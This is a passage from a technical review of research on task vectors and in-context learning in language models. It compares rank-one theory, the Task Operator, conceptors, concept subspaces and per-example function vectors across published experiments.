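Adding a second direction makes a two-way mapping possible. If $x$ and $y$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the rank-two matrix $yx^\top + xy^\top$ sends each to the other. This is why Dong and colleagues expect a full prompt to handle two-way tasks where a single vector fails. They treat copying as the case $y = x$ and antonyms as $y = -x$.

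### From linear attention to a language model

The proof is correct, but it covers only one pair, and copying the alphabet takes 26. A rank-one matrix that copies "a" correctly also sends "b" to a multiple of "a". If LLaMA 7B applied such a matrix to the whole representation of a letter, its vectors couldn't copy the alphabet or convert it to uppercase. They do both, with 98% and 91% accuracy respectively. The copying result is supposed to confirm the theory, but it shows that something in the real model goes beyond rank one.

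The experiments on small transformers could not have revealed this. Dong and colleagues tested injected vectors there only on problems in which $W$ itself has rank one, so all the right answers to a prompt lie on one line. They also rescaled answers to a standard length before scoring them, which left only the sign to get right. The injected vector performed about as well as one ordinary demonstration on these problems, which agrees with the conjecture but is an easy test of it.

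A language model has also learned about letters from training. A single "a → A" in the prompt can be enough for it to answer "B" for "b", because the example indicates which learned task to apply. The linear transformer has to estimate a matrix from the examples alone.

Then there is the query itself. In the linear model, the answer appears in a half of the state that is empty for the query, so the query's own content can't pass straight into the answer. Language models use one residual stream for both. Suppose a lowercase letter has the representation $u + s$ and its uppercase partner $u - s$, where $u$ stands for the letter and $s$, of length 1 and at right angles to $u$, for its case. Adding the output of the rank-one matrix $-2ss^\top$ to the lowercase query gives

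$$(u + s) - 2ss^\top(u + s) = u - s$$

and the same operation sends $u - s$ back to $u + s$. It works for every letter. Real representations are unlikely to be this neat, but the example shows that rank one is not an obstacle by itself if the model can build on the query's state.

The weaker idea that the vector acts as one demonstration still stands, and it would be enough to explain the failure without any limit on rank. An ordinary demonstration such as "a → A" doesn't indicate that uppercase letters should become lowercase, so a model given only that example would have no basis for swapping in both directions.

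The evidence here is mixed. In Llama 13B, vectors without visible demonstrations scored 51% on the two-way tasks, and one ordinary demonstration scored 45%. The two were about equal on factual tasks, at 69% and 70%, but the vector did better on grammatical changes (85% against 56%) and translation (74% against 58%). If the vector is a demonstration, it is often a much better one than a typical example. The ICLR 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* fits these results better. It renames the 2025 "Linear Combination Conjecture" "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and describes the demonstration as "distilled" from the originals. The rank-one argument doesn't depend on how the distillation works, since any single pair $(x^*, y^*)$ gives the matrix $y^*x^{*\top}$. But the looser conjecture is harder to refute, because almost any good result could be attributed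 to a well-distilled demonstration.

### What the attention maps add

Dong and colleagues looked for evidence in real models by computing saliency scores for the attention between tokens. The score multiplies each attention weight by the sensitivity of the model's error to that weight, so it is high where the weight is large and the error depends strongly on it. At layer 10, the output tokens of the demonstrations drew mainly on their own pairs, as if the model were merging each input with its output. At layer 12, the final arrow drew broadly on all the outputs. Injecting the vector worked best at the next layer, 13.

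They also altered one demonstration at a time and measured how far the extracted vector moved. Altering later demonstrations generally moved it more. A version of their linear model predicts this pattern if information can flow only forwards, as in a language model, and if training randomly drops some positions.

That condition matters because without it the linear model doesn't need task vectors and does equally well on prompts with no arrows. With random dropping, the blend at the arrow becomes a useful backup copy of the demonstrations. Many language models are trained without dropout, but Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalisation could disturb the states enough to have a similar effect, which is plausible, though they don't test it.

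The saliency maps and the perturbations make it more likely that the arrow gathers information from all the demonstrations, with extra weight on recent ones. They don't establish that the arrow holds a blended input and a blended output, or that the later layers use it as an example, because a state that encoded only "swap the case" would also draw on all the demonstrations. How closely the contributions combine additively in real models has to be measured separately, and this matters most for prompts whose examples disagree.

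The blend fits less well with the words that some task vectors decode to. One half of it is a sum of the demonstrated outputs, and Dong and colleagues point out that this would explain why task vectors often decode to words from those outputs. The capitals vector of Todd and colleagues fits this explanation. But their antonym vector and the French-to-English vector of Hendel and colleagues decoded to words that describe the task, such as "negate" and "translate", and a sum of sample answers shouldn't be especially close to such words.

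In the linear theory, the vectors form at the separator, but in the small transformers of Yang, Lin and colleagues, they formed only when there was no separator. The regression problems given to those transformers have a single number as output, so every possible $W$ has rank one, and the rank limit can't explain why the vectors were often weak.

### Other explanations for the missing direction

A rival theory predicts the same failure on letter case. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* analyses models that add a task vector to the residual stream in the manner of word2vec, an older method of representing words in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In its purest form, the answer is the query plus a fixed vector $v$. A two-way task then requires

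$$x + v = y, \qquad y + v = x$$

Adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$, so pure addition can copy a word but never swap two different ones. Later layers could process the sum in more complicated ways, but Yang, Cho and colleagues found that an injected vector's effect passes through these layers in a largely linear way. They studied trained vectors, not states copied from two-way prompts. Still, if roughly the same linear map applies to every query, the vector will push every answer in roughly the same direction, while a two-way task needs opposite shifts for the two words in a pair.

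The dummy query in the source prompt may be a more mundane cause of the missing direction. If that query is "D", the model may already have computed by the last arrow that the answer should be lowercase, and the copied state may carry "make lowercase" into the new run. The vector would then succeed on uppercase queries and fail on lowercase ones. Over many prompts, this would produce the half-score pattern in the table without any limit on rank. Copying and antonyms would still work, because their operation is the same whichever member of the pair is the dummy query.

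Grouping the results by dummy query would test this. If vectors made with "D" worked well on other uppercase letters, and vectors made with "d" worked well on lowercase ones, the model would have inferred the whole two-way rule and the extraction would have captured one branch. The published scores combine all the prompts, so they don't show whether this happens. Function vectors would probably not avoid the problem, because averaging over prompts with both kinds of query would blend the two branches.

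### Are antonyms really negatives?

If antonyms fitted the case $y = -x$, the representation of "cold" would have to be the exact negative of that of "hot". This is implausible for the full hidden states. Both words are English adjectives that describe temperature, and exact negatives can't share any nonzero component. Such words also occur in similar contexts, so representations learned from text tend to place them near each other. The relation might hold along a narrower direction, such as one from cold to hot, once we remove what the words have in common. Dong and colleagues infer the relation from the vector's success rather than measuring it.

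A simpler explanation for that success is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction for "hot" and "cold", so the model doesn't need to identify which side of the pair it has received. It does need to do so when translating between English and French or changing tense. Letter case is less clear, since "swap the case" is also one instruction. But in ordinary text, a model presumably has to convert to a particular case far more often than it has to swap case, and the copied state may reflect the more familiar operations.

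Even the antonym result is only a partial success, since it is ten points below the prompt's. This result alone is not enough to tell whether the geometry encodes negation or the model has learned the opposite relation as a whole.

### Injecting several vectors

If one vector acts as one demonstration, several vectors should act as several, and their rank-one matrices could add up to a matrix of higher rank. Dong and colleagues therefore inject a vector at every arrow in a prompt with visible demonstrations, whereas the ordinary method changes only the state at the last arrow. A prompt with four demonstrations has five arrows, including the one after the query, so they make five task vectors, each from a separate ten-demonstration prompt, and replace the state at each arrow with one of them.

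These are the average scores on the two-way tasks:

| Visible demonstrations | Llama 13B, prompt alone | One vector | Several vectors | Pythia 12B, prompt alone | One vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% | 41.9% | 53.1% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% | 50.8% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 55.7% | 58.8% | 59.6% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 57.9% | 59.4% | 60.3% |

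Using several vectors works better than using one in every row, but never by much. With four demonstrations in Llama 13B, the gain is 2.1 points, and repeated trials varied by about one point around each average. In Pythia 12B, the gains are all below one point. If rank were the main bottleneck, using five vectors instead of one would probably help more.

With four visible demonstrations, the new method also draws on more examples, 54 in total, compared with 14 for the single-vector method and four for the plain prompt. Some of the gain may come from the extra examples. The researchers also report accuracy at whichever layer worked best, an advantage the plain prompt doesn't have.

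They attribute the small gains to the last arrow mattering most. In a language model, only the last arrow can attend to the entire prompt, whereas in the linear theory every arrow has access to the whole prompt and contributes equally. This explanation fits the conflict tests of Hendel and colleagues, in which a vector at the last arrow usually overrode the demonstrations. It also means that the extra vectors go to positions with little effect on the model's output, so the experiment is a weak test of whether two-way tasks need more than one vector.

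The five vectors might also be too similar. They all come from the same mixed task, so each could have the same trouble with direction. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that complex tasks rely on several vectors for different subtasks, and here the natural subtasks are the two directions. One could extract a separate vector for each direction, where the single-task scores are high, but something would still have to choose between them for each query.

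### Concept subspaces

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding task information in dozens of directions. The researchers examined 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, in Llama 3 8B. For each query, they ran one prompt with 12 consistent demonstrations and another with corrupted ones, for example with shuffled answers. They then looked for a small subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) that would repair the corrupted run.

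At layer 30 of 32, they compared hidden states with the target answers and kept the directions that accounted for 98% of the shared variation. This left 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. If $P$ is the projection onto this subspace, the repair is

$$h \leftarrow h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Accuracy was 40.0% in the corrupted run and 66.0% in the clean one. Replacing the whole state in the corrupted run raised accuracy to 65.5%. Replacing only the 73-dimensional part raised it to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap between the two runs. Replacing the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect on accuracy.

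The controls make it unlikely that the subspace's size alone explains the effect. In a related test, the researchers used states from a different relation to redirect the model's answer. This succeeded in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, compared with 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with one estimated from an unrelated task.

Tang and colleagues have good evidence that a small part of the state carries most of what the patch restores. But the 73 dimensions serve all 34 relations together, and each patch still inserts a single vector, which can have components along any number of them. The result therefore doesn't show that a two-way task needs 73 directions where a task vector supplies one. The limit in Dong and colleagues' theory concerns how the later layers turn that vector into a response to the query, which can't be inferred from the size of the subspace.

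The inserted state also comes from a clean run on the same query, so for the query "France" it may contain "Paris" as well as "capital of". This is more likely because the state is inserted near the end of the network, where function vectors have almost no effect. The number of dimensions also makes it more likely. Labels for 34 relations could account for at most 34 directions, so the other directions must reflect differences between answers within a relation.

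All the relations in the experiment run one way. To test letter case, it would need to move the subspace part of the state from one query to another, once between two lowercase letters and once from a lowercase letter to an uppercase one. If only the first transfer worked, the state would contain a direction of conversion chosen for the original query. An extraction method would then almost have to make its output depend on the query, as some newer operators do for reasoning problems.

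## Reasoning problems, where the effect of the examples depends on the question

One question in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, is about ducks that lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at two dollars each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. Demonstrations can show a model how to lay out such a solution, but the steps have to come from the question. A single vector, added unchanged to every question, seems unlikely to have the same effect as the demonstrations.

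Xiong and colleagues tested this on eight tasks. Two have one-word answers: English-to-French translation and plurals. In three others, the model has to convert a sequence of 5 to 12 letters to uppercase, reverse it, or remove repeated letters (so "g e h d h h" becomes "g e h d"). The last three are GSM8K, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options each). They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion, and included eight demonstrations in every prompt.

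They compared their own method, the Task Operator, with the three kinds of extracted vector and with conceptors, which multiply the hidden state by a matrix. The Task Operator starts from an exact description of what demonstrations do to a single attention head.

### One attention head, with and without demonstrations

Consider one head at one token of the query. For each position $i$ up to that token, the head computes a raw score $s_i$ and a vector $v_i$ to pass on. Its output $u$ is the average of the vectors $v_i$, weighted by $e^{s_i}$. Let $C$ be the positions of the demonstrations, $Z$ the sum of $e^{s_i}$ over all positions, and $Z'$ the sum over the positions outside $C$. Splitting the average into two parts gives

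$$u = \frac{Z'}{Z}\sum_{i \notin C} \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z'}\,v_i + \sum_{i \in C} \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z}\,v_i$$

or, more briefly,

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if the demonstrations were masked, $w = Z'/Z$ is the share of attention on other tokens, and $b$ is what the head retrieves from the demonstrations. The identity holds exactly for any query and any attention pattern.

The demonstrations therefore change the head's output by

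$$u - u' = b - (1 - w)\,u'$$

which depends on $u'$, and so on the query. Suppose the output is a single number, with $w = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$. If $u' = 2$, the output becomes 1.9, a change of −0.1. If $u' = -1$, it becomes −0.2, a change of +0.8. No single added number can produce both changes, and the best compromise, 0.35, is off by 0.45 each time. The problem is smaller when the head pays little attention to the demonstrations, because $w$ is then close to 1 and the change is nearly the same for both inputs.

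Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) derived a similar result in *Learning without training* for the small network that follows attention in each layer. Running the model with context is equivalent to running it without context after a low-rank update to that network's weights.

### Where the approximation enters

The identity saves no work by itself, because computing $w$ and $b$ for a new question means running the model with the demonstrations again. Xiong and colleagues therefore compute them for 32 other questions and use the averages. Each token of the fixed template, such as "Output", gets its own $w$ and $b$ for every head. All tokens of the question's content share one set of values, and all generated tokens share another. In a new run without demonstrations, each head's output $u'$ is then replaced by

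$$\bar w\,u' + \bar b$$

If $w$ and $b$ were exact for the new question in every layer, this would in principle rebuild the run with demonstrations. The averages can't do that because they are the same for every question. A question about percentages might lead a head to attend mainly to the one demonstration that uses percentages, but $\bar b$ averages what the head retrieved for all 32 questions. Only the head's own output still varies with the question, and the operator scales it by a fixed factor.

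This method doesn't need correct answers to the 32 questions, so it avoids the filter that Todd and colleagues applied to their source prompts. However, Xiong and colleagues kept only questions on which the prompted model finished within the token limit, and this filter favours short solutions.

### How much of the prompt's gain each method keeps

The table shows accuracy without and with demonstrations, and the share of the difference that each method keeps. A method that scores halfway between the two keeps 50%, and one that scores below the zero-shot prompt has a negative share. The figures are averages over the four models, except in the last two rows, which cover only the Qwen models because demonstrations barely helped the Llama models there.

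| Task | Zero-shot | Prompt | Task vector | Function vector | In-context vector | Conceptor | Task Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 69% | 64% | 51% | 0% | 59% | 99% |
| Plurals | 4% | 79% | 82% | 61% | 1% | 47% | 96% |
| Uppercase | 0% | 100% | 90% | 84% | 0% | 89% | 100% |
| Reverse | 0% | 45% | 10% | 16% | 0% | 7% | 100% |
| Deduplicate | 0% | 43% | 8% | 45% | 0% | 6% | 79% |
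| GSM8K | 57% | 83% | 26% | 12% | 3% | 17% | 78% |
| MATH500 (Qwen) | 21% | 59% | 15% | 8% | 2% | 12% | 80% |
| GPQA (Qwen) | 19% | 36% | 15% | −12% | 7% | −13% | 82% |

Task vectors and function vectors keep more than half of the gain on the one-word tasks and most of it on uppercase, but very little on reversal and the reasoning problems. The Task Operator keeps at least 78% in every row.

Deduplication fits this pattern less well. Function vectors kept about 70% of the gain in the two Qwen models and only 6 or 7% in the two Llama models. In the larger Qwen model, they averaged 56% accuracy over ten random sets of demonstrations, compared with 64% for the Task Operator. So a fixed vector can sometimes keep much of the gain even when the answer depends on the whole input.

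The 100% for reversal is also an average of unequal results. The Task Operator scored above the prompt in both Llama models (31% against 22% in the smaller one) and below it in both Qwen models. When Xiong and colleagues averaged over 32 questions instead of 8 in the larger Llama model, accuracy moved closer to the prompt's on both tasks, falling on reversal and rising on deduplication. They take this as a sign of faithfulness, but it concerns only accuracy, not the predicted probabilities that Kwon and colleagues designed their Linear Task Vector to match.

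In the Llama models, demonstrations raised or lowered accuracy on MATH500 and GPQA by at most 2.5 points, and the Task Operator brought no clear gain. Xiong and colleagues argue that the operator copies the effect of the demonstrations rather than improving accuracy in general. But the demonstrations had almost no effect to copy here, so an operator that did nothing would have looked just as faithful. On GPQA, both Llama models scored about 25% with or without demonstrations, which is the score expected from guessing.

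### Better reasoning or better-formed answers?

Some of the zero-shot scores are suspiciously low. The Qwen models got 18% and 21% on GPQA, which is below chance. Llama 3.1 8B got 38% on GSM8K, while the smaller Llama model got 58%.

The scoring may explain this. Xiong and colleagues took the final answer from the text after the words "The answer is" and stopped the model after 512 tokens. Every demonstration ends with that phrase, but the zero-shot prompt only asks the model to think step by step. A model that solved the problem but worded its conclusion differently, or ran out of tokens, got no credit. Part of the gain from prompting with demonstrations is therefore probably that the model finishes within the limit and states its answer in the expected form.

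The results of a transfer test are open to the same doubt. With the GSM8K operator, Qwen3 4B scored 51.2% on MATH500, the same as with MATH500's own operator. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42%, compared with 51% with MATH500's own operator and 19% without any. On GPQA, the transferred operator helped little. The two models scored 22% and 21% with it, while both scored 33% with GPQA's own operator. The researchers conclude that the operator captures a partly reusable form of step-by-step reasoning. But an operator that mainly made the model write a brief solution ending in "The answer is" and a number would also transfer to MATH500 and help less on GPQA, where the answer is a letter. Counting the zero-shot solutions that lacked the phrase would help decide between the two explanations.

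The comparison between methods still holds despite this objection, because all of them were scored the same way and a faithful method should also keep the form of the answer. But we can't attribute the fixed vectors' low scores to lost reasoning alone.

### Stable averages and important sites

Averaging $w$ and $b$ makes sense only if they vary little between questions. Xiong and colleagues checked this on translation, reversal and GSM8K, for every combination of layer, token position and head. In 81% of cases, the standard deviation of $w$ across prompts was less than a tenth of its mean. In 92%, the vectors $b$ from different prompts had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. Operators made from two separate sets of eight demonstrations also agreed closely, with correlations above 0.96 for $w$.

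This is good evidence that the operator reflects the task more than the particular examples, but it is weaker than the percentages suggest. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 still differ by about 45% of that length. The directions of $b$ were least stable on GSM8K, where one would expect the effect of the demonstrations to vary with the question. Most sites have little influence on the answer, so the overall percentage can be high even when there is variation at the few that matter. On deduplication in Llama 3.1 8B, going from 8 to 24 questions hardly changed the stability figures but raised accuracy from 20% to 29%. The researchers suggest that the extra questions mainly improve the estimates at a few critical sites.

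They looked for those sites by switching off the operator at one layer and token position at a time and measuring how much the probability of the prompted model's own answer fell. For uppercase, the important sites were mostly at template tokens in certain layers. Reversal also depended on the letters of the query, and deduplication depended mainly on the tokens being generated. A vector placed at one template token would miss many of these sites.

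A sparse operator still needs more than a handful of sites. Keeping only the top 1% reduced accuracy to nearly zero in almost every case, but the top 20% was nearly enough for uppercase and reversal. On deduplication in Qwen3 8B, keeping the top 20% raised accuracy from 66% to 83%, above the 77% achieved with the prompt. So pruning can improve the answers while making the operator a less faithful copy.

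Much of the Task Operator's advantage comes from being applied at more token positions. On reversal in Qwen3 4B, it scored 39% when applied at every position and 8% when applied only to template tokens. On GPQA, the scores were 33% and 22%. For translation, applying it only to template tokens was enough.

### Does the change have to involve multiplication?

Xiong and colleagues also tested $w$ and $b$ separately to see whether adding a vector in more places was enough. They refit each one at the template tokens of Qwen3 4B, and with either one alone, accuracy was zero on all five one-word and letter tasks.

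They infer that the two parts work only together. But function vectors, which involve only addition, reached 95% on the uppercase task in the same model, so the task can't require multiplication. The separate additions probably interfered with one another when applied at every head in every layer. That would also explain why $b$ alone gave 35% on GSM8K, far below the model's 75% with no intervention.

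Conceptors approach the question from the other side, since they multiply and add nothing. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, stack the hidden states from $n$ demonstration prompts as the rows of a matrix $X$ and compute

$$R = \frac{X^\top X}{n}, \qquad C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}$$

They then replace a new hidden state $h$ with $\beta C h$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. Along a direction in which $R$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, $C$ multiplies the state by $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$. This factor is close to 1 for directions in which the source states are large and close to 0 for the rest. A conceptor therefore softly filters what the model has already computed from the query, and $\alpha$ controls how much passes through.

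In GPT-J, conceptors reached 52% on antonyms, 82% on capitals and 59% on French, whereas adding the average hidden state gave 21%, 32% and 19%. This cruder vector also did poorly for Todd and colleagues, so it is not a demanding baseline. In the newer comparison, conceptors did no better than task vectors on most tasks and kept only 7% of the gain on reversal, so dependence on the query is evidently not enough by itself. The settings may have lowered the conceptors' scores, though. Xiong and colleagues fixed both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1.0, while Postmus and Abreu searched for good values and found $\alpha = 0.1$ best in nearly all of their experiments, though in other models.

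Clearer evidence for a query-dependent change comes from Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*. They run a model on solved questions with and without demonstrations, and fit a correction to the difference in each layer's attention output:

$$\Delta O \approx Z\,\Delta W + \Delta b$$

$Z$ holds the combined head outputs from the run without demonstrations, $\Delta W$ is a full matrix, and $\Delta b$ is a fixed vector. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 73.5% on 12 classification tasks without demonstrations and 78.6% with them. The fixed vector alone gave 72.8%, the matrix alone gave 80.6%, and both together gave 80.7%.

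The fixed part did little harm here and contributed almost nothing. The matrix worked without it because a full matrix can rotate and mix directions, whereas $w$ is one number per head and can only scale. Some of the matrix's benefit may come from differences between tokens within a question rather than differences between questions, because the matrix allows a different change at each token, while the fixed vector is the same at every token.

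On GSM8K, the full correction raised the Llama model's score from 51% zero-shot to 70%, matching the demonstrations. The larger Gemma 2 27B scored 82 to 84% with the correction, compared with 80% without demonstrations and 88% with them.

### Vectors generated for each question

Another option is to keep adding vectors but generate new ones for each question. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, do this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-2 processes the question, and a linear layer turns GPT-2's final state into one vector for each layer of the large model. They train GPT-2 and the linear layer on correct answers and leave the large model unchanged. On 20 kinds of task, Llama 3 8B averaged 62% with these vectors and 55% with 16 random demonstrations.

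Mathematics was an exception. The generated vectors scored 26%, random demonstrations 27%, and demonstrations chosen for similarity to the question 29%. Kang and colleagues suggest that many mathematics problems follow patterns, so a closely matching worked example is especially useful. The Task Operator's averaged $\bar b$ can't isolate such an example either.

In-Context Routing changes where the model attends instead of adding a vector. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing* (titled *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere* in its 2026 conference version), trained a small network to adjust the raw attention scores for each question, using directions extracted from many demonstration prompts. They trained it on 25,000 questions from five datasets and tested it on those five and seven others. Routing raised Llama 2 7B's average score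 from 50.5% to 59.9%, but demonstrations gave 66.8%. With Qwen2.5 7B, routing averaged 80.2% and demonstrations 77.5%.

Xiong and colleagues trained both methods, generated vectors and In-Context Routing, on 8 to 128 examples and compared them with the Task Operator on deduplication and translation. The Task Operator did better in every comparison except one, in which the generated vectors were trained on 128 examples. In-Context Routing never scored above 6.2% on translation, but it had a tiny fraction of its usual training data. These results are better evidence of how little data the Task Operator needs than of which method is best.

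Both trained methods learn from correct answers across many tasks and receive only the question when used, so neither is a record of particular demonstrations.

### Giving up the single vector

A task vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. The Task Operator uses about 132,000 for each template token, and the same number again for the question's content and for the generated text. A conceptor for the same model has nearly 17 million, which take up 67 megabytes. Storage is hardly an obstacle for the Task Operator, since caching eight GSM8K demonstrations takes about 190 megabytes of working memory.

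The loss of portability matters more. A function vector from a list of word pairs also works in an ordinary sentence, but the Task Operator has separate values for tokens such as "Output", and it isn't obvious where they should go in a prompt without those tokens. Xiong and colleagues always extracted and applied the operator in the same template, but the results still varied across the three templates they tested. On deduplication in Qwen3 8B, the operator scored 66% and the prompt 77% with one template, but with an arrow as the template they scored 8% and 35%.

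The operator is also weaker evidence of how the model represents a task than a single vector is, because it acts on every head in every layer and so can succeed even if the model forms no compact summary of the examples. But it is not subject to the rank-one limit that *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives for a single added vector.

The operator's dependence on the question can also fade. As the number of demonstrations grows, they take up more of each head's attention and $w$ approaches zero. The question can still influence $b$ in the exact identity, but averaging removes that influence, so $\bar w u' + \bar b$ approaches the fixed vector $\bar b$. This may be why the operator got worse on reversal and deduplication when Xiong and colleagues put many demonstrations in one prompt, though they attribute the decline to noisier replay.

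To fix this, they split the demonstrations into batches of eight, extract an operator from each batch and average the operators. With 64 demonstrations, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on deduplication from 28% to 46%. The method relies on every batch showing the same rule, because an average of operators for different rules may not carry out any of them.

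## Prompts whose examples are ambiguous or disagree

A set of demonstrations often doesn't show a single rule consistently, and only one or two of them may contain the information that matters.

A prompt's examples can be ambiguous or disagree in three ways. Some examples may be clear while the rest are ambiguous. "Put → put" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", so an example like "buy → bought" is needed to tell which task is meant. Some examples may contradict the rest, as when nine English words are translated into French and a tenth into Spanish. Or the examples may include an exception for certain inputs, as when every word is translated into French except the names of animals.

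Clear examples should outweigh ambiguous ones, even when only a few are clear. An example that disagrees with the rest may be a mistake, which should be ignored, or an alternative, which should count in proportion to how often it appears. An exception should determine the answer for the queries it covers and have no effect on others. A method that handles one of these cases well may therefore fail on another.

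### A vector for every example

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined prompts in which only a minority of the examples are clear. Like Opiełka and colleagues, they summed the outputs of the function-vector heads for each prompt separately instead of averaging over many prompts.

To find out what example $i$ contributes, they block the last position from attending to anything except that example and the query. The heads' outputs then add up to a vector $v_i$. After doing this for all $n$ examples, they fit the vector $v$ of the unblocked prompt as a weighted sum:

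$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights are the same for every prompt in a batch, so $w_2$ is the weight of whichever example comes second. With three or five examples in Gemma 2 2B, the fitted sum and the real vector had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925. The mean $R^2$, the share of the variation the fit explains, was at least 0.875.

The result goes beyond the fact that an attention head's output is always a weighted sum of what the head retrieves. A head's attention weights depend on the whole prompt, so blocking most of the examples could have changed them completely. The same fitted weights also have to work for many prompts.

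When Wang and colleagues fitted each prompt's vector with example vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and $R^2$ was 0.70 to 0.80. Much of the match therefore comes from what all examples of a task have in common. The prompt's own examples account for the remaining improvement, which is real but smaller than one might infer from the cosine of 0.925. In a second control, they scrambled the directions of the example vectors, and the fit fell to nearly zero.

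In an ordinary run, later examples attend to earlier ones, so $v_5$ can contain information from the first four examples as well as the fifth. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on an isolated run, in which the examples can't attend to one another, and the sum fitted about equally well. This is good support for the conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector blends the demonstrations, though the researchers measured function vectors rather than task vectors.

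A close geometric match doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, so Wang and colleagues also injected the fitted sums into zero-shot prompts. According to their slides for the paper, the sums recovered at least 97% of the real function vectors' accuracy. The real vectors may themselves be much less accurate than the full prompt.

A small check with 20 examples gave less even results. On country capitals, the sum reached 94% of the real vector's accuracy in Gemma 2 2B and 112% in Gemma 2 9B. On a past-tense task with many ambiguous verbs, it reached 88% and 82%. Long ambiguous prompts may involve interactions between examples that fixed weights can't express, but two models and two tasks are limited evidence.

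### Attention to the clear examples

The past-tense task is one of five in which Wang and colleagues mixed about two ambiguous examples with each clear one. In another, the model has to translate English into French, and "menu → menu" could be either a translation or a copy. In a third, it has to capitalize the first letter of a word, so "Jupiter → Jupiter" is ambiguous but "indigo → Indigo" is clear.

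These are the fitted weights for five-example past-tense prompts in Gemma 2 2B:

| Position | Kind of example | Weight, isolated run | Weight, ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ambiguous | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2 | clear | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 3 | ambiguous | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 4 | clear | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 5 | ambiguous | 0.35 | −0.01 |

In the isolated run, the last example has the largest weight even though it is ambiguous. Heads tend to attend more to recent examples, and the clear examples only partly offset this. When the examples can attend to one another, the two clear ones contribute the most and the last one contributes almost nothing.

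The weights can show this only because the clear examples always came second and fourth. If their positions had varied between prompts, a single shared set of weights would have averaged out the difference.

The function-vector heads' attention follows the same pattern. In ten-example past-tense prompts, three clear examples together received 32% of the attention in the isolated run and 61% in the ordinary run. In the ordinary run, the clear example in third position received 27%, and no ambiguous example received more than 6%. On tasks without ambiguous examples, letting ten examples attend to one another instead spread attention more evenly and weakened the preference for recent ones.

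Even when the examples are isolated, the heads attend more to the clear ones, but the difference is smaller. In five-example prompts from Wang and colleagues' slides, the heads of Gemma 2 2B gave 21% and 23% of their attention to the two clear examples and between 12% and 15% to each ambiguous one. Four of the other five models show a similar pattern, but the largest, Gemma 2 27B, shows hardly any difference in this setting.

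A rule that only three examples in ten reveal can dominate a function vector, because the selection happens inside the model before the vector is extracted.

Averaging over prompts can still undo this. If every source prompt contains a clear example, each prompt's vector favours the right rule, and so will the average. If only 10 prompts in 100 contain one, the other 90 vectors come from prompts whose examples also fit the rule "repeat the word". Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly helps, since it removes any prompt whose examples were all like "put → put" and on which the model then gave "sing" as the past tense of "sing".

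### Where a head attends and what it retrieves

Attention between examples could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or what they retrieve from the examples. A head's attention depends on how well its query state matches a key state at each earlier position. The head then retrieves another vector, the value state, from each position in proportion to that attention.

Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by recording all three kinds of state in the isolated run and the ordinary run and then combining them. Let $F(QK, V)$ be the best accuracy with the resulting function vector, where 0 means that the states come from the isolated run and 1 that they come from the ordinary run. The contribution of the query and key states is

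$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

and the formula for the value states, $\phi_V$, is the same with the roles exchanged. This is a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain between contributors. It averages the gain from changing the query and key states first with the gain from changing them second.

For example, suppose accuracy is 40% when all states come from the isolated run, 55% when only the query and key states come from the ordinary run, 42% when only the value states do, and 60% when all three do. The total gain is 20 points. The query and key states contribute $\frac{1}{2}(15 + 18) = 16.5$ points, and the value states contribute $\frac{1}{2}(2 + 5) = 3.5$.

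The researchers computed this for 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and layout. The query and key states contributed at least five points of accuracy in 146 of them. The value states did so in 56, and in all but three of those the query and key states did too. The change in the value states sometimes lowered accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore comes from better selection among the examples, and less comes from changes in what each example contributes.

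Another experiment tested whether this selection depends on the demonstrations or on the prompt's query. The researchers replaced either all the demonstrations or only the query, then took the query state at the last position from the altered prompt. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations did more damage. In an example on the slides, the vector's accuracy fell from 52% to 19% with unrelated demonstrations and to 39% with a different query. The query mattered more only on the capitalisation task.

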